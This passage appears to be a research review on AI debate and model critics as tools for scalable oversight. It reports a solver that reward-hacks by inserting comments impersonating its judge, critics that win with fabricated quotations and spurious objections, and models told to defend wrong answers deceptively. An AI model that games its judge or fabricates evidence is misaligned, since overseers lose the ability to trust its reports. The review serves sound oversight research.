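Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, studied what happens when debaters try harder to win. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, so that they could select the most successful arguments for either side. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge liked best raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. However, selecting the best criticisms helped no more than choosing them at random, and adding a round of replies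 made the results on formal mathematics worse.

They also noticed a way for an honest critic to lose. They had switched off the model's private reasoning to save money, so a critic often announced several "flaws" and realised that they weren't flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to doubt the critic.

### Scientific facts and human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, instead of using problems with checkable solutions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, with no hidden text to quote from. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

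Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Adding an opponent therefore helped judges find the truth, but the false side still won more than 40% of the debates. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges usually began close to 50% and finished at 84%. Besides the quotations, the two experiments differ in that many of Carro and colleagues' judges started with a false belief and their debaters had to keep their arguments short. Even so, 57.6% is probably the better guide to short debates in which neither side can prove what it says.

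Several judges together did better than one. When groups of people took a weighted vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language models gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In discussions among copies of one model, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, wrong minorities corrected their answer more often than right minorities abandoned theirs.

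### When the critic learns to lie

In all these experiments on tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters were existing models following instructions, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained its debaters. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems, another criticised its solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The solver earned reward for convincing the judge, and the critic for preventing that.

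Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known correct answers, which would be missing in a real use of debate, reached 77.3%. When instructed to give wrong answers, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. This is good evidence that an opponent can make a false answer a losing strategy on questions of this kind.

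But the critic could win with falsehoods too. When the researchers set no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, using a Qwen3 model, critics also won with spurious objections.

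The critic behaved worst when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. In the story debates, software would have exposed a fake quotation immediately, but here the judge could have checked the quotations against the solution and didn't. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage, so a second exchange was worthwhile when the judge was weak.

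Finally, the researchers used the known correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. This critic was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth, even though critics in a separate test had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately.

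## How well models find errors in each other's work

A critic may recognise that a solution is wrong but be unable to show a judge the mistake. Refuting a lie takes both abilities, and researchers have measured them separately, usually without a debate. In these studies, one model or person produces a piece of work, another looks for mistakes, and the researchers compare the objections with a list of known errors.

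The results depend on where the mistakes come from. Most of the evidence concerns natural mistakes, which the author made by accident, and planted mistakes, which a researcher added to sound work. In a few experiments, somebody writes a mistake to escape notice, as a dishonest debater would.

### Recognising an error and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, classify summaries as flawed or not, and describe the flaws. Each model learned all three tasks, so it should have been able to describe any flaw it could recognise.

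To compare these skills on one scale, they had a model write two summaries, then chose the better one in two ways. In one, the model picked the summary it rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model criticized each summary, and people decided which criticism was valid and more serious. Picking by rating led to better summaries than picking by criticism, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The ratings apparently reflected information about quality that the criticisms left out. Some of that information may not have concerned particular flaws, since a model could have learned that a certain writing style often goes with poor summaries.

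The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle in which the model had to set several variables to true or false so as to satisfy every condition in a list. A wrong answer breaks at least one condition, so a criticism could always prove it wrong just by naming one. The models were still better at telling that an answer was wrong than at naming a broken condition. On six-digit addition and reading questions, they were better at pointing out an error than at telling that an answer was wrong.

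Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people then looked for problems, some with the help of eight criticisms from a model. Those with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without, so even with help people missed more than half of the flaws. The two groups' objections were about equally likely to be valid (71% and 73%).

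### Critics trained to find bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). For most of the training data, paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked the programmers to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This partly selected for bugs that were hard to find, and people did have more trouble catching them than ChatGPT's own bugs.

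Programmers from the same group also reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. In blind comparisons, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a person's 63% of the time for natural bugs and more than 80% for planted ones. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely do better than the models. The programmers wrote shorter reviews, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

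CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer criticisms were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for training. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own and were about as thorough.

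In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a person had rated flawless. When the critic objected to an answer, a second person reviewed it with the objection to hand, and 24% of the time found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. So the critic found errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections were wrong or made little difference.

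McAleese and colleagues also found cases where explaining an error worked better than recognising it. They trained a separate model to estimate whether somebody had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, critics still identified the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a model that misses an error when asked for a single score may still find it when writing a review.

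### A critic that objects to everything

Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. It catches nine of those ten and objects to 12% of the 90 correct answers, which is about eleven false alarms. More than half of its objections are then mistaken. If it objected to every answer, it would never miss a wrong one, but the judge would learn nothing from its objections, because objecting to a correct answer would be as easy as objecting to a wrong one.

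Some models report errors in correct work. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 reported errors in all 247 correct proofs it checked. GPT-5.2 did so in 12%. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar problem when models check whether a mathematical statement in Lean matches the original in words. The models catch most mismatches but raise so many false alarms that people have to filter the results.

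In a debate, the author can answer a false objection and the judge can check it. This should work when the objection contains an invented quotation or an arithmetic mistake. An objection that is literally correct but doesn't matter is harder to deal with. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that strictly checks each step of a proof. The system found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one valid proof for dividing by numbers that could be zero under the stated definition. Experts assume these numbers are positive, but a judge who didn't know this might side with the critic.

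Honest arguments also contain real errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of correct and flawed reasoning for oversight research, built so that researchers can tell whether a judge rejects a wrong answer because of its actual flaw or for an unrelated reason. One collection includes arguments, written by an early version of GPT-4, for the correct verdict on 648 computer programs. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of these arguments. If one exposed flaw were enough to lose a debate, an honest debater using them could have lost about half the time.

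In some subjects, experts don't agree on what counts as a flaw. In the same project, two doctors checked 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgical medicine. Both objected to 598 of them, but only one doctor objected to another 479, about a fifth of all the sentences.

### Checking the critic's objections

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by training one model to criticise a proof and another to check the criticism. Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The critic listed the problems it found and predicted the mathematicians' score. At first, its reward depended mainly on how close its prediction was.

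A critic could still earn the full reward for a false objection. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in its ninth line, so the correct score is 0. A critic that invents an error in the second line and predicts 0 gets the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the critic's analyses and used those ratings to train the second model. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating, so an accurate prediction based on an invented error earned little or nothing.

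The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predictions stayed just as accurate. But the second model provided both these ratings and the training reward, so part of the increase may reflect the critic learning what that model rates highly rather than writing better analyses.

Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The critic analysed each proof several times, and an objection counted only if most of the second model's checks confirmed it. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' opinions.

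The researchers think checking an objection is easier than finding one, and say that models learn to check objections from fewer examples. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge does the checking. They also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate critic model easily found flaws.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this training "debate-like" because it has a claim, an objection and a check on the objection. However, the critic does best by agreeing with the mathematicians' scores and gains nothing by winning. It therefore has no incentive to attack a correct proof, unlike the critics in the debate experiments that learned to win with false objections. The drawback is that somebody has to provide reliable scores first, and debate is meant for questions where people can't easily do that.

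### Mistakes in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 natural mistakes that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the models tested in spring 2025, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. The 6.1% figure makes false alarms look more common than they were, because SPOT counts any genuine error missing from its list as a false alarm (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026).

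A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on SPOT's 29 errors in proofs and equations from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26. Part of the improvement over o3 comes from an easier set of errors and more flexible matching of reported errors to known ones. Some of the retractions may also have been in the newer models' training data.

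One error was a false claim about certain mathematical spaces. Gemini accepted the claim when it read the paper once, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. An expert judge could check such a counterexample without trusting the critic.

Google also offered a version of the tool based on an earlier Gemini model to authors before two computer science conferences. More than 90% of survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful. About 12% at one conference and 35% at the other said it had identified a significant gap in their theory. But only 56% and 65% described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual, and authors complained that it sometimes marked correct proofs as wrong.

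Planted errors give a clearer count of what a critic misses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them by itself and 71.6% as part of a system that reads a paper one passage at a time. The system did best on flawed experiments (85.2%) and false claims (83.3%), and worst on small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign (47.3%). A manual check of 40 planted errors confirmed 33 as real errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not have scored 100%.

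In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table shows some results from tests between March and June 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 66 | 704 |
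| Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 made about seven comments for every planted error it found. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and some of the other comments may describe real problems in the original papers. But in a debate GPT-5.5 would have to choose one comment, and knowing which one will win is harder than including a real error somewhere in a long list.

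Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted a statement that the researchers had reported every measurement they took, and no system asked about it. An omission leaves no false sentence to quote, but a debater could still ask the author to show where the paper reports the missing information, much as an opponent can ask a liar to name the clause in a contract.

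### Copies of a model miss the same errors

Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers didn't uncover more errors, but combining different models did. Nguyen and colleagues also found that six models together caught 83.3% of their planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. These results are a problem for self-play, where both debaters are copies of one model.

The evidence is mixed, though. When Son and colleagues gave o3 four attempts at each paper, the share of errors it found at least once rose from 18% to 38%. Changing the instructions can also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, a relatively small model, found the errors in 137 of 140 incorrect solutions to olympiad problems across twelve different prompts.

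More attempts also mean more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. After ten readings, someone would have to check about 100 suspected problems to find one critical error. This would be slow for a human judge, and an opponent who can make only one objection would need a reliable way to choose it.

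### Mistakes written to escape notice

One of the collections assembled by Recchia and colleagues contains deceptive answers to 191 difficult science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, edited the answers to fool non-experts who could search the internet and use a calculator. They also recorded the first false step in each answer, so researchers can check whether a critic finds it.

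*Theoria* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 95 deliberately corrupted proofs. The model caught 83.2% of them when it judged each proof as a whole and 94.7% when it checked one step at a time. Most of the improvement came from hidden premises, which are assumptions that a proof relies on without stating or justifying them. The model caught 20 of these 32 errors when judging whole proofs and 29 when checking each step. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. Narrowing a debate to a single step should therefore help against a liar who slips in an assumption, though it wouldn't help a debater who can't tell which of a million steps to examine.

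*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a test with a liar that could respond to questions. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each for up to twelve rounds. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether to accept each answer without knowing about the deception. Haiku rejected about 94% of the wrong answers. When the researchers told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing, Haiku still rejected about 91%, and the difference could be due to chance.

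These lies failed even without an opponent to expose them. But Haiku may have rejected some answers because it knew the correct one, without finding the flaw in Sonnet's argument. Sonnet was also following instructions to lie and hadn't been trained to deceive this judge.

### Has finding errors improved faster than hiding them?

The closest comparison is the study by Saunders and colleagues, in which the same model wrote and criticised each summary, so the two sides were equally strong. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest models'. But the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster with size.

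However, nobody had asked these models to hide anything, so the result shows only that criticism kept up with honest mistakes as they became rarer and subtler. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would continue if training rewarded the author and the critic for their results, as debate would.

McAleese and colleagues had less success with difficult programming competition problems. They generated solutions to each problem until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Human judges then had twenty minutes to identify the correct solution without running the code. Showing the judges a criticism of each solution didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected this was because they had used far more computation to find the solutions than to criticise them. A dishonest debater could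 gain a similar advantage by generating many false arguments and keeping the most convincing one. A fair comparison of lying and refuting would therefore have to give both sides the same amount of computation as well as the same model.

Scores for finding natural and planted errors have risen since 2025, but these experiments don't measure how well successive models can hide errors. None trains equally strong models to hide and find errors and compares the results as both improve. In a 2024 experiment described by Recchia and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, but a smaller model checked them. The debate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash used evenly matched copies, but its solver learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, which left few hidden errors to study.

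McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert subtle bugs, and a model trained this way would act as the liar in such a test. The test would also have to include correct work and count the critic's false alarms, because otherwise a critic could win by objecting to everything.
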